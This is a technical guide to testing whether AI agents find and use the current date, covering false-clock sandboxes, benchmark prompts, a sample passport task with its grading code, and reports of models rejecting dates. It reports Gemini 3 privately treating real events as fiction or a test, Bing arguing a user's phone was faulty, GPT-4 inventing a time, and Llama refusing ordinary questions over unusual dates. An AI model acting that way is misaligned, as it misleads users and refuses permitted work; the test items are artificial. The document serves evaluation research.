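libfaketime changes some traces and leaves others alone. It shifts the file modification times that programs see, so a file from today appears to date from the simulated present. If the tester has already redated the files by hand, the shift applies on top and can push them years past the clock. The faketime manual from Debian gives the variable that turns the shifting off, `NO_FAKE_STAT`. But libfaketime does not rewrite the contents of files. On Linux, the text file `/proc/stat` includes the machine's start-up time as a count of seconds since 1970, and in a container with libfaketime that count still gives the real date.

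### What a false date breaks

Secure websites identify themselves with certificates that have a start date and an expiry date. A browser or command-line tool compares both with its own clock. Public certificates rarely last much longer than a year, so they all appear to have expired if the clock is set to 2031, and appear not yet valid if it is set far enough in the past. The README for a small library called libtimefreeze, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, describes using this deliberately to make the same certificate pass or fail a test by changing only the false date.

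Certificate failures stop an agent from doing many ordinary tasks, such as installing a Python package, copying a project from GitHub or reading a web page. The error message may also mention an expired certificate, which can alert the agent to a problem with the date. If the agent then decides that the clock is faulty, the tester has measured its troubleshooting as much as its habit of checking the clock.

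Other tools compare dates too. Debian's package manager can reject a package index that is too old or dated in the future. The build tool `make` compares modification times to decide what to rebuild, and warns of clock skew when a file's modification time is in the future. Many online services reject login tokens and signed requests if the time in them is wrong. A large jump forward can trigger scheduled jobs and clear caches, and libfaketime's README mentions trouble with automatic software updates. A stopped clock breaks programs that wait for time to pass.

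Before testing a model, the tester should complete every task with an ordinary script under the false date. If the script fails, the task is unsuitable or the sandbox needs repair. Tasks that require downloads can use a local copy of the packages, served with a certificate that the tester creates to be valid on the false date.

### SCLATE: a clock that skips idle time

A test that spans several days needs a clock that moves, but few testers can wait for weeks. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) describe a system developed at Apple that runs agents through long simulated periods. One of the benchmarks they used, MetaClaw, has 346 rounds of work over 30 workdays, or 40 calendar days. The original version showed time passing only through dates in the prompts. Jung and colleagues replaced those dates with a simulated clock that also sets the file modification times an agent sees.

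The clock has two modes. Let c be the simulated time. While the agent or a background job is working, the clock advances by the real time that passes, Δt:

c ← c + Δt

When nothing is running, it jumps to the time t of the next scheduled event:

c ← max(c, t)

Taking the larger value stops the clock from moving backwards if the event is already overdue. The clock needs to run in real time while the agent is working because programs have their own timers. If it skipped ahead to the next morning while the agent was waiting for a software test, the test might appear to have taken ten hours and be cut off.

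Across 100 MetaClaw runs, the 40 simulated days took a median of 5.9 real hours, a speed-up of about 162 times. In one run that Jung and colleagues traced in detail, 70 jumps skipped 39.5 simulated days in 22 real seconds, and the agent was working for almost all of the remaining 11 hours.

To check that jumping did not affect the results, they used 50 scenarios from GAIA-2, a benchmark in which events such as email replies arrive while an agent works. They ran each scenario seven times on GAIA-2's own software, on SCLATE with jumps, and on SCLATE without them. Events arrived within two seconds of their scheduled time in all three versions, and the pass rates overlapped. Because the clock runs while a model generates text, a slow model uses more simulated time, so scores on tasks with deadlines partly reflect the model's speed.

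SCLATE sets the clock with libfaketime. Excerpts from the MetaClaw runs in the paper's appendix show that the simulated date reached the agents. On workday 23, the coding harness Claude Code began the session with text that gave the date as 15 April 2026, and a harness called Hermes gave that as the date the conversation started. Other excerpts show agents getting the simulated time from shell commands and memory software attaching it to saved notes.

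These excerpts are good evidence that the false clock worked, but weak evidence that agents choose to check it, because the harness had already read the clock and put the date in the prompt. The prompt and the clock agree, as they do in a test that runs on the real date, so an agent could date its files correctly without running `date`. To use a system like SCLATE for a clock test, the tester would have to remove the harness's date line or run the harness outside the simulated environment.

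The dates are also close to what some of the models would assume. SCLATE's MetaClaw runs begin in March 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.8's training data ends. That gap is reasonable for studying memory, the purpose of these runs, but a clock test needs a wider one.

### FutureSim: news released day by day

When a task involves current events, the news has to match the clock. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive that releases articles one day at a time. Its agents answered 330 forecasting questions about events between January and March 2026, after the tested models' training cutoffs. The simulation began on 24 December 2025. An agent could search the news and revise its forecasts for as long as it chose, then call `next_day()` to advance the date.

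The archive has 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. About 7.12 million were available on the first day, and another 244,000 arrived over the following 88 days. The articles come from Common Crawl News, which saves a copy of each page on a known date, so the archive does not include publishers' later edits.

Goel and colleagues took several steps to keep the agent from seeing information from after the simulated day. They stored the articles in folders by date and let the agent see only those up to that day. The search tool enforced the same limit, even if the agent asked for later dates. The sandbox blocked web access, except for the connection to the model. They chose a search model whose training ended in mid-2025, so that its ranking of articles could not reflect later events.

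They built their own archive because the date filter of Brave, a commercial search service, had failed. On the simulated date of 30 January 2026, an agent searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics, limiting the results to 1–30 January. Brave returned a wiki page dated 9 January whose summary named all three medallists in the race on 8 February. Someone had evidently updated the page after the race, but its listed date had not changed. A date filter on a live search engine is therefore not enough for a clock test set in the past.

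A dated archive also does not set the system clock. FutureSim gives the agent each new date when it calls `next_day()`. Its sandboxing program, bwrap, leaves the host's clock unchanged, so a tester would have to set the clock separately to make `date` agree with the news. An archive of real news also works only for past dates, so it could not be used to simulate 2031.

### A worked set-up

In the following set-up, the sandbox from the earlier example runs in a Linux virtual machine with no internet connection and its clock set to 14 March 2031. The harness runs outside the machine, so it keeps the real date and can still reach the model. The agent has an ordinary user account, `agent`, that cannot change the clock.

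The tester first turns off time synchronisation, both in the virtual machine's host settings and inside the machine. The tester then creates the project with the clock set to 20 February 2031 and moves the clock forward, so that the project's date differs from the clock's. The tester runs the commands below from a script as the administrator, after setting a user name and email address in git.

```
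timedatectl set-ntp false
timedatectl set-timezone UTC
date -s '2031-02-20 15:00:00'

mkdir /work && cd /work && git init
echo '2.4.0 (2 September 2029): fix CSV import' > CHANGELOG
git add CHANGELOG
export GIT_AUTHOR_DATE='2029-09-02T16:00:00Z'
export GIT_COMMITTER_DATE='2029-09-02T16:00:00Z'
git commit -m 'Release 2.4.0'
chown -R agent: /work

date -s '2031-03-14 10:30:00'
journalctl --rotate
sleep 2
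journalctl --vacuum-time=1s
```

The last three commands clear the system log, which would otherwise show the real start-up date and the clock changes. The tester should keep the script outside the machine.

The next commands check the visible dates. They should run as `agent`, through the same tool the model will use, because another account may have different settings. The expected result follows each `#`.

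```
date                               # 14 March 2031, just after 10:30
python3 -c 'import time; print(time.ctime())'     # the same
touch /tmp/t && stat -c %y /tmp/t                 # 2031-03-14
uptime -s                                         # 2031-03-14
git -C /work log --all --format='%aI %cI'         # 2029-09-02, twice
find / -xdev -newermt '2031-03-15' 2>/dev/null    # nothing
find / -xdev -newermt '2026-10-01' \
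  ! -newermt '2031-02-20' 2>/dev/null             # nothing
grep -rlE '2026-10|Oct(ober)? 2026' \
  /work /home /etc /var/log 2>/dev/null           # nothing
curl -sI https://example.com                      # nothing
```

The first `find` command looks for files dated later than the clock. The second looks for files still dated October 2026, the month of the test. It will probably list some that the system wrote when it started, which the tester can redate with `touch` or delete if they are temporary. The `grep` command searches the text of files for the same month. If `curl` prints anything, the machine has a network connection and the agent could read the real date from a web server.

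Finally, the tester reads the rendered prompt and one sample tool result for dates that the harness has added. If the real date turns up there and the tester cannot remove it, the answers still point to different sources:

| Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2031 | System clock, or a file created during the run |
| 20 February 2031 | Modification times of the project files |
| 2 September 2029 | Changelog or git history |
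| 7 October 2026 | Date inserted into the prompt |
| January 2026 | Memory |

The harness should run `date` again after the agent finishes and check that the clock has advanced by the amount of real time that has passed. If a synchronisation service was left running and reset the clock to 2026 during the run, an agent that read the clock correctly will appear to have taken the date from the prompt.

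## Writing tasks that need the current date

Once the sandbox is ready, the tester has to decide what to ask the agent. The simplest choice is a *direct date question*, such as "What is today's date?" The alternative is an *incidental date task*, which the agent can only complete correctly if it has the date, although the request doesn't ask for it. Examples include:

- naming a report with a pattern such as `report-YYYY-MM-DD`
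- booking a table for next Friday
- checking whether a certificate has expired
- writing a search query for the latest advice on something.

A model that correctly answers direct questions about the date may still fail incidental tasks. The question "What is today's date?" explicitly asks for the date. In an incidental task, the model has to notice that the date matters and that its default date is probably wrong before it has any reason to run `date`. It then has to use the result. The small models in the verb-tense experiments often failed to use the year even when it was in the prompt.

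An agent can also complete an incidental task without seeing the date. If it saves a file as `report-$(date +%F).md`, the shell fills in the date. In an example from *JudgeMix* (2026), an agent working with a simulated phone app needs to filter by yesterday's date, so it writes Python code that subtracts one day from `datetime.now()`. Both methods read the system clock, so a tester should count them as lookups.

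In *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?*, a Cursor user complained that the agent wrongly put 2024 in file names, documentation and search queries. One request that reproduced the problem was "Generate daily log for today." According to the user, the errors stopped if someone gave the agent the date or ran a script to fetch it, which suggests that the agent could use a date but didn't look for one. But this is only one user's report, and the user doesn't name the model, say how many times they tried each request, or describe asking the agent directly for the date.

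### Making the date matter

An incidental task is useful only if a wrong date leads to a wrong result. Suppose the sandbox clock shows 14 March 2031 and the model's default date is January 2026. A certificate that expired in 2025 has expired on either date, so an agent that never checks the clock will get the right answer anyway. A certificate that expires in June 2030 is a better choice because it is valid on the default date but expired on the clock's date.

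The wording should also allow only one correct date. On a Wednesday, "next Friday" may mean in two days or in nine. The phrase is safer with the clock set to Friday 14 March 2031, because it then most naturally means 21 March.

Search queries are harder to score. A good query may not need a year, so an agent that leaves it out has not shown that it knows the date. (Questions about recent events have the further problem that the tester needs an up-to-date answer to compare with.)

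### How existing benchmarks supply the date

Several public agent benchmarks include tasks that depend on the date. They were not designed as clock tests, and their published scores do not separate date errors from other mistakes, but they are useful examples of how to supply the date.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) gives models 34 tools for messages, reminders, weather and similar jobs, including `get_current_timestamp`, which returns the current time. The system prompt contains no date and only tells the model not to assume values and to ask about ambiguous requests. To set a reminder for "this Friday", the model has to call the clock tool and calculate the date, so these tasks test both reading a clock and calculating with dates.

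ToolSandbox scores a run by its *milestones*, events that should happen, and its *minefields*, events that must not. If M is the run's average match with the milestones, from 0 to 1, then

score = M if the run hits no minefield, and 0 otherwise.

The clock tool appears in 296 milestones, more than any other tool. These probably come from far fewer than 296 different requests, because the benchmark repeats its scenarios with altered sets of tools. Some of these alterations would suit a clock test, such as one that replaces tool names with uninformative ones (`messages_0` for `send_message`), which would make a clock tool less of a hint to check the date.

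In 224 of the 1,032 scenarios, Lu and colleagues withheld a tool that the model needed, sometimes the clock. In one of these, GPT-4 made up the current time and passed it to a tool that calculates the difference between two times. This triggered a "minefield", an event that the test forbids, so the run scored zero. In another scenario, where the clock was available, GPT-4 read it but calculated "next Friday 5PM" by adding 6 days and 16 hours for no apparent reason. A test that checked only the final reminder would not have distinguished this arithmetic error from a failure to read the clock.

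ToolSandbox's scores are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models, but they show a problem with testing abstention alone. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 76.8 out of 100 on the scenarios with a missing tool, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. On tasks that required several tool calls, Mistral scored 9.5 and GPT-4o 80.1. Mistral was so poor at using tools that it rarely misused them. A tester should therefore only give a model credit for declining to guess a date if it can complete the same task when it has the date.

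AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. The paper *Position* (2026) describes it as having nine everyday apps, 750 tasks and about 100 fictitious users whose past activity fills the apps. "Yesterday" therefore has to mean the day before the simulated date. A prompt in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tells the agent to get the date from the phone app's clock, "never from your internal clock". A version in *PEARL*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), also allows Python's `datetime.now()`. With these prompts, AppWorld tests whether an agent follows an instruction to read the clock and then calculates correctly, but not whether it would check the clock without being told.

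*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) includes another AppWorld prompt with a rule to find the actual date "rather than assuming an arbitrary date". Developers probably add such rules because they don't expect agents to check reliably on their own, but neither the rules nor overall scores show how often agents guess. Jung and colleagues recently measured AppWorld pass rates from 48.4% to 70.1% for three models in several harnesses, but didn't report how many failures involved dates.

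τ-bench tests customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, begin the airline agent's policy document with the sentence "The current time is 2024-05-15 15:00:00 EST." The agent needs this time because customers can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. It can cancel a basic economy ticket booked at 16:00 the previous day, but not one booked at 14:00 that day unless another exception applies. The airline tasks therefore test reading a date in the prompt and calculating with it. The retail policy gives no current date, and its rules mostly depend on the status of an order, such as "pending" or "delivered".

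The τ-bench airline tasks don't test whether an agent reads the clock. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists 14 airline tools from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and none returns the time. An agent that ignored the date in the airline policy and assumed it was January 2026 would conclude that every reservation was more than 24 hours old. It would wrongly refuse to cancel some newer reservations but would treat older ones correctly.

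The fixed time was still in use in October 2025, when *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduced the policy in an example of an error by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o completed about 35% of the airline tasks in 2024. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, completed 30%. Because the prompt includes the date, a low score on these tasks is not evidence that a model does not read the clock.

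*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that supplied the scenarios for checking SCLATE's clock. Its agents use a simulated smartphone and can call `get_current_time` or wait for a chosen period. In one of the benchmark's 160 Time scenarios, the agent messages the colleagues its user is due to meet "today" and orders a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. The agent needs the date to find the right colleagues, but the main difficulty is acting at the right moment. The scoring program accepts delayed actions up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

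GPT-5 at high reasoning effort passed none of the Time scenarios when the simulated clock ran while it generated text, but passed 34.4% when Froger and colleagues paused the clock during generation. A failure may therefore only show that the agent was slow. In newer runs by Jung and colleagues, which didn't pause the clock, the best pass rate was also 34.4%. The scoring program checks actions that change something, such as sending a message, and ignores actions that only read information, so a pass doesn't show that the agent read the clock.

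### When there is more than one clock

An agent that checks the date may read the wrong clock. *AgentProg* (2025) describes an agent that operates a simulated phone by running Python code on another computer. Tasks use the phone's date, which differs from the real one. The prompt marks `datetime.date.today()` as wrong because it reads the other computer's clock. The prompt in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) avoids this mistake by instructing the agent to run `adb shell date`, which reads the phone's clock, before any reasoning about time.

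The simplest setup for a clock test runs everything the agent can reach on one machine. If the test needs two machines, the tester should either set both clocks to the same date or give them different dates and tell the agent which one to use. Otherwise, an agent that reads a clock correctly may appear to have guessed.

### Four matched conditions

An agent may fail a task because it didn't check the date, couldn't read the clock or miscalculated. To tell these causes apart, the tester can run the same request in four conditions that differ only in how the agent can get the date.

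| Condition | Tools | Added to the system prompt | Similar existing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt date | Read and write files | "The current date is 14 March 2031 (UTC)." | τ-bench airline tasks |
| Unmentioned clock | Read and write files, run commands | Nothing | The Cursor user's complaint |
| Mentioned clock | Read and write files, run commands | "The command `date` prints the current date and time." | AppWorld with the prompts above |
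| No source | Read and write files | Nothing | ToolSandbox without its clock tool |

The file tools should only work inside the project folder and should not return timestamps. Otherwise an agent in the no-source condition could find the date in a system log. The description of the command tool should not mention dates, because that would alert the agent to the clock in the condition where the clock is meant to go unmentioned.

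The sentence about `date` gives the model a fact and lets it decide whether to check the date. An instruction such as "Always run `date` first" would mostly test whether the model follows instructions.

The tester then compares the share of runs with a correct result in each condition:

| Conditions compared | What differs | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No source and prompt date | The date in the prompt | Whether the model can use a date it already has |
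| No source and unmentioned clock | The command tool | Whether the model finds and uses a clock unprompted |
| Unmentioned and mentioned clock | The sentence about `date` | Whether failures come from not thinking of the clock |
| Mentioned clock and prompt date | A clock to read or a date in the text | Whether reading the clock causes errors |
| Unmentioned clock and prompt date | The command tool and the date in the prompt | How much a developer would gain by supplying the date |
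| No source and mentioned clock | The command tool and the sentence about `date` | The combined effect of having a clock and knowing about it |

Suppose a model succeeds in 95% of runs when the prompt gives the date, 90% when the prompt mentions a clock, 40% when a clock is available but not mentioned, and 0% when there is no source for the date. The model can evidently use a date and read a clock, but it often doesn't check the clock without a reminder. If the rate were also 40% when the prompt mentioned the clock, the reminder would have made no difference. The tester should then look in the command log for failed commands or for clock readings that the agent ignored.

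If correct results are common when the model has no source for the date, the date is probably leaking from the prompt or the files. The tester should also record the abstention rate in this condition, as in the baseline.

An agent can use the command tool to calculate as well as to read the clock, so the calculations should be easy enough to do without code. A high success rate when the agent has the date in its prompt and no command tool confirms that they are.

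Asking the model "What is today's date?" in the same four conditions is also useful. With a clock available but not mentioned, a model might answer correctly in 95% of runs but complete only 40% of the incidental tasks. If it nearly always completes those tasks when the date is in the prompt, it can find the date when asked but often doesn't recognise that a task needs it.

### One task in all four conditions

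The following task uses the virtual machine from the previous section, with its clock at 10:30 UTC on 14 March 2031. A file called `passports.csv` replaces the changelog and git history. As before, the tester creates the project on 20 February 2031 by the sandbox clock. The file contains:

```
name,expires
Amal,2025-06-30
Boris,2026-05-31
Chloe,2030-08-31
Dev,2031-03-05
Esther,2033-01-31
```

Many countries issue adult passports for ten years, so this list would look normal in either 2026 or 2031 and doesn't give away the current date. The request is the same in every condition:

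> Read /work/passports.csv. Save the names of everyone whose passport has expired, one per line, in /work/expired-YYYY-MM-DD.txt.

The agent needs the date twice, once to compare with the expiry dates and once for the file name. (The pattern in the file name is a small reminder that a date is needed. A tester who wants no reminder can ask for `expired.txt` and check only the names.)

In the three conditions with a date source, the correct result is a file called `expired-2031-03-14.txt` that lists Amal, Boris, Chloe and Dev. With no source, the agent should say that it needs the current date and should not create a dated file. It may add that Amal's passport has expired, because a model with training data up to January 2026 can tell that June 2025 has passed.

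The expiry dates fall between the dates that the agent might use, so the names in a wrong answer point to the source of the error:

| Names in the file | Likely source of the date |
|---|---|
| Amal | Memory (January 2026) |
| Amal, Boris | Real date inserted into the prompt (7 October 2026) |
| Amal, Boris, Chloe | Modification time of the project files (20 February 2031) |
| Amal, Boris, Chloe, Dev | The 2031 date in the prompt or on the clock |

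The file name and the list inside the file can also be based on different dates. An agent might name the file correctly with `$(date +%F)` but judge the passports by its default date, and list only Amal. A test that checked only the file name would pass this agent.

The late-morning start avoids disputes about time zones, so the tester can require 14 March as the date. No passport expires within a week of the date on the clock, so the results don't depend on whether a passport is still valid on its expiry date.

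When a run crosses midnight, either date is acceptable in the file name. For example, an agent might read the clock at 23:55 on 14 March and save the file at 00:05 on 15 March. If the prompt places the user in New York and the clock reads 00:05 UTC on 15 March, it is still the evening of 14 March for the user. An agent that uses 15 March has read the clock but not converted the time, and the tester should record this separately from a failure to check the clock.

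Prompts should give time zones precisely. τ-bench's policy gives a time in May as "15:00:00 EST", but New York is on daylight time in May, so its clocks would show 16:00 at that moment. Giving the time in UTC avoids this problem.

The harness can check the result with this Python function, which runs outside the sandbox on a copy of the project folder:

```python
from pathlib import Path

EXPIRED = {"Amal", "Boris", "Chloe", "Dev"}

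def passed(folder, start, end, has_source):
    files = list(Path(folder).glob("expired-[0-9]*.txt"))
    if not has_source:
        return len(files) == 0
    allowed = {f"expired-{t:%Y-%m-%d}.txt" for t in (start, end)}
    return (len(files) == 1
            and files[0].name in allowed
            and set(files[0].read_text().split()) == EXPIRED)
```

Here `start` and `end` are Python `datetime` values that give the sandbox's UTC date and time just before and after the run. Because both are recorded, a run that crosses midnight needs no special handling. To require a local date, the tester first converts both values to the local time zone.

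In the no-source condition, the function would also pass an agent that crashed or did nothing. The harness should confirm from its log that the agent opened `passports.csv`, and someone should check whether the agent's final message says the date is missing. Before running a model, the tester should try the function on a few handmade folders, including one with the right file, one with a file containing only Amal's name, and one with no file.

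## When the prompt, the clock and the model's memory disagree

In the four conditions above, the agent has at most one source for the date besides its memory. In everyday use it often has several, and they can disagree. If someone opens a conversation on Monday and comes back on Thursday, the prompt may still give Monday's date while the clock shows Thursday's. A tester can create such conflicts to find out which source an agent relies on.

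### Changing one source at a time

A tester can set the dates in the prompt and on the clock, but not the date in the model's memory. The simplest design starts with the same date in the prompt and on the clock, then changes one of them.

| Condition | Date in the prompt | Date on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 14 March 2031 | 14 March 2031 |
| Earlier prompt | 18 June 2029 | 14 March 2031 |
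| Earlier clock | 14 March 2031 | 18 June 2029 |

The design needs one case where the clock has the later date and one where the prompt does. If the prompt has 2029 and the clock has 2031, an agent that answers 2031 may trust the clock or may just prefer the later date. When the dates are swapped, an agent that trusts the clock will answer 2029, while one that prefers later dates will still answer 2031.

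The project files should be older than both dates, because a file from 2031 on a machine whose clock shows 2029 adds another conflict. The passport task also needs an extra row for a passport that expires in April 2028. Without it, an agent using 18 June 2029 would list the same two people as an agent using the real date in October 2026.

After each run, the tester checks the log for a clock reading and compares the date the agent used with each source.

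| Did the agent read the clock? | Date it used | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clock | It preferred the clock to the prompt |
| Yes | Prompt | It had both dates and kept the prompt's |
| Yes | Memory | It disregarded both |
| No | Prompt | It accepted the prompt's date without checking |
| No | Memory | It disregarded the prompt |
| No | Clock | It probably saw the date elsewhere, such as in a new file's timestamp |

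The tester should also record whether the agent mentioned the conflict to the user.

Runs in which the agent reads the clock may not be typical, since something may have made the prompt's date look doubtful in those runs and led the agent to check. If it reads the clock in 20 runs out of 100 and uses that date in 18 of them, it might still have used the prompt's date in most of the other 80 had it seen the clock there too. The harness can test this by inserting a finished clock call and its result into the conversation before the agent replies. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with agents that advise people about appointments.

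The size of the gap probably matters too. An agent might accept a clock that is a day ahead of the prompt and reject one that is five years ahead, so it is worth testing several gaps. (A one-day gap may only reflect time zones.)

Testing several pairs of dates is better than testing one, because the date can affect answers to questions that don't depend on it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six open models ordinary test questions and changed only the date in the system prompt. When the date changed from one to another between 2024 and 2026, typically 6.6% of a model's answers switched between right and wrong, although its overall score moved by only about two percentage points. A small difference between two conditions with different dates may therefore be unrelated to which source the agent uses.

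### Date lines that templates and harnesses add

A tester can also create a conflict by accident. Open models come with a *chat template*, code that turns a list of messages into the text the model receives. Zahran and colleagues examined the templates of their six models. All six print a fixed training cutoff followed by a current date:

| Model | Cutoff in the template | Current date, if the developer supplies none |
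|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | Always 26 July 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | Host's clock |
| SmolLM3 3B | June 2025 | Host's clock |
| Granite 3.3 8B | April 2024 | Host's clock |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 October 2023 | Host's clock |
| gpt-oss-20b | June 2024 | Host's clock |

The host here is the computer that prepares the prompt, which is usually not the sandbox. If the sandbox clock shows 2031, five of these templates will still insert the real date into the prompt, and Llama 3.1's will insert a 2024 date.

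For Granite and Mistral, the date line is part of a default system prompt, which disappears when the developer supplies another one. Suppose a tester uses no system prompt in the unmentioned-clock condition and a one-sentence system prompt about `date` in the mentioned-clock condition. The model then gets the real date only in the first condition, which makes the comparison unfair. Supplying a short system prompt in every condition avoids this.

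Templates that normally read the clock can also insert a fixed date. Llama 3.2's template falls back to 26 July 2024 when the software that fills it in is too old to supply the current date. Zahran and colleagues found that date in a public leaderboard's records of a run on 27 September 2024. None of the eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards they audited fixes the date by default. A tester can set the date for a Llama model with the `date_string` option. If a model has no such option, the tester can replace the system prompt or edit the template.

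In chat apps and coding tools, a date line can also go out of date during a long conversation. A harness could rewrite that line before every reply, but many providers charge less when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, so changing a line near the top can be expensive. Adding the time to each new message instead keeps the earlier text unchanged.

### Which date is the right answer?

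Both the prompt and the clock can be wrong, so the agent should not always trust one over the other. The order of the dates can help it decide. A date before the end of the model's training data cannot be today's, since the training data cannot contain text from the future. A prompt date that was correct when written may now be earlier than today's date, but it cannot be later.

| Order of the dates | What it suggests | Best estimate of today's date |
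|---|---|---|
| k, p, c | The prompt is out of date | c |
| p, k, c | The prompt is wrong | c |
| c, k, p | The clock is wrong | p |
| k, c, p | The prompt or the clock is wrong | Unclear without another source |

The top row becomes less convincing as the gap between the prompt's date and the clock grows. If a conversation began a minute ago and the clock is more than four years ahead of the prompt, a badly set clock explains the gap better than an old prompt does. An agent in a sandbox set to 2031 sees such a gap whenever the platform inserts the real date into the prompt, so it may be reasoning well if it answers "7 October 2026".

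The right date also depends on the task. A log file should normally use the machine's own clock, even if that clock is wrong, so that its entries match those of other programs on the machine. A restaurant booking should use the actual date.

A tester who wants a pass or fail result should therefore choose a conflict with one defensible answer, or say in the task which clock to use. Conflicts without a clear answer are better for describing what an agent does than for grading it. If a tester does grade them, an agent that reports both dates and explains its choice should get full credit.

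### Reports of models that rejected the date

The best-known case is from February 2023, when Microsoft was testing its search chatbot, Bing Chat. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces a conversation in which a user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film would not come out until 16 December 2022. When asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it changed the year to 2022 and suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a fault or a virus.

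Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, quotes an earlier reply: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." The model had the right date at that point but got the comparison wrong. The evidence is screenshots the user posted on Reddit. Willison concluded that they probably weren't a prank, because other users were reporting similar behaviour.

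Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to Diplo's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data included nothing after 2024. Karpathy showed it articles and images from 2025, and it replied that they were AI-generated fakes. He then realised he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the year.

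This case is weaker evidence than it looks because Karpathy thought he had an early version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. If so, the model rejected a user's word and documents, but its prompt may not have contained the correct date.

Other reports about Gemini 3 do involve a correct date in the prompt. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it to edit her work with a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. According to the reasoning summary that Google displays, the model decided to treat her account of recent events as fiction, but its edits gave no hint of this. In February 2026, another user asked who led the US Department of War and got a correct answer, but the reasoning summary described the 2026 search results as possible satire. That user found the model's final answers nearly always reasonable.

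A user of Kagi Assistant, a chat service, reported the same kind of reasoning from GLM-4.7. The model noted a timestamp of 6 May 2026 in its input and described it as in the future. The request had nothing to do with the date, so the example doesn't show whether the mistake would have made an answer wrong. The same user also reported that the service's research tool had added "2025" to a search query.

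Some complaints are about the harness as much as the model. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's web app but gave the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Someone replied that the web app gives the model tools for finding the date. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* reports a similar difference between Google's coding tool and its web app. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, by contrast, the model gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but still described fires in January 2025 as being in the future. As with Bing, it had a date and failed to compare another date with it.

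Each of these reports is a single observation. People post the strange conversations and not the ordinary ones, so the reports can't show how often models reject a date. They are still useful for designing a test, because a tester who examined only the final answer in Blair's case would have found nothing wrong. Where a model's reasoning is visible, the tester should save it and search for words such as "future", "fictional" and "simulated".

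### Llama models and implausible dates

Zahran and colleagues provide some controlled evidence of rejection. Besides testing ordinary dates, they used a program to search for dates that would change each model's output as much as possible. With a date in the year 3846 in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's score on multiple-choice questions that did not depend on the date fell 36.5 percentage points from 70.8%. Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 points on the same questions with a date in 1941.

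Much of the loss came from refusals. Given a date in 1963, Llama 3.2 3B told a user that the date was invalid because it was before the birth of the computer. On two of the tests, 61% of this model's answers that went from right to wrong were refusals. The template's cutoff line seems to contribute, because most of the loss disappeared when the researchers changed the cutoff so that 1941 and 1963 came after it.

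But an unusual year alone is not enough to cause the problem. When the researchers kept the day at 14 July and tried years from 1 to 9999, Llama 3.1 8B never lost more than 5.2 points on either of two tests. The large losses came from particular dates that the search had found, and the four models from other developers showed no statistically significant loss. A prompt date of 14 March 2031 is therefore unlikely to make these models refuse everything. An easy way to check is to give the agent a few tasks that do not need the date, with and without the date line.

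### Is it reasonable to doubt a supplied date?

Distrust of the date in a prompt has some basis, because developers often test agents in environments with false dates. τ-bench's airline policy always gives the date as 15 May 2024. OpenAI's simple-evals, one of the packages that Zahran and colleagues audited, hard-codes 1 April 2024 into two of its prompts. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) describes agents whose task clock showed a fictitious date while a wiki they were editing showed the real time. If developers also train models in environments like these, the models could learn that dates in prompts are often false. Blair speculated that Google had trained Gemini 3 on too many evaluations, so that it tended to mistake ordinary requests for tests. Her examples fit that explanation but do not test it.

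Doubting the date in the prompt does not give a model a reason to believe its default date. If one prompt in five gave a false date, the prompt's date would still be right 80% of the time, whereas the default date is almost never right. A model should expect the current date to be later than anything in its training data. If it doubts the prompt, it should look for a clock or say that it is unsure, rather than fall back on its training cutoff.

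Wrongly doubting a date also usually does more harm than wrongly trusting it. A model that treats a true date as fiction may dismiss accurate search results or tell a user that real events never happened. If the date is false because the task is a simulation, the tester usually wants the model to use it. The exception is a task with serious consequences outside the simulation, such as deleting files that have passed an expiry date, where checking a second source is worthwhile.

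### When an agent knows the date but does not use it

An agent may accept the clock's reading and still give a wrong answer. Su and colleagues gave agents a conversation in which a user had booked an appointment, such as a health check, and noted how to prepare for it. The user then returned and asked how to plan the evening. In some runs the appointment was the next day, and in others it had passed 30 or 120 days earlier. The agents could call a tool named Clock, which always gave the correct date within the simulation.

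The table shows the results for cases where the appointment had passed and the prompt gave no date. The last column excludes replies that the scoring could not classify.

| Model | Replies in which it read the clock | Readings followed by advice that treated the appointment as upcoming |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 |
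| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | None |

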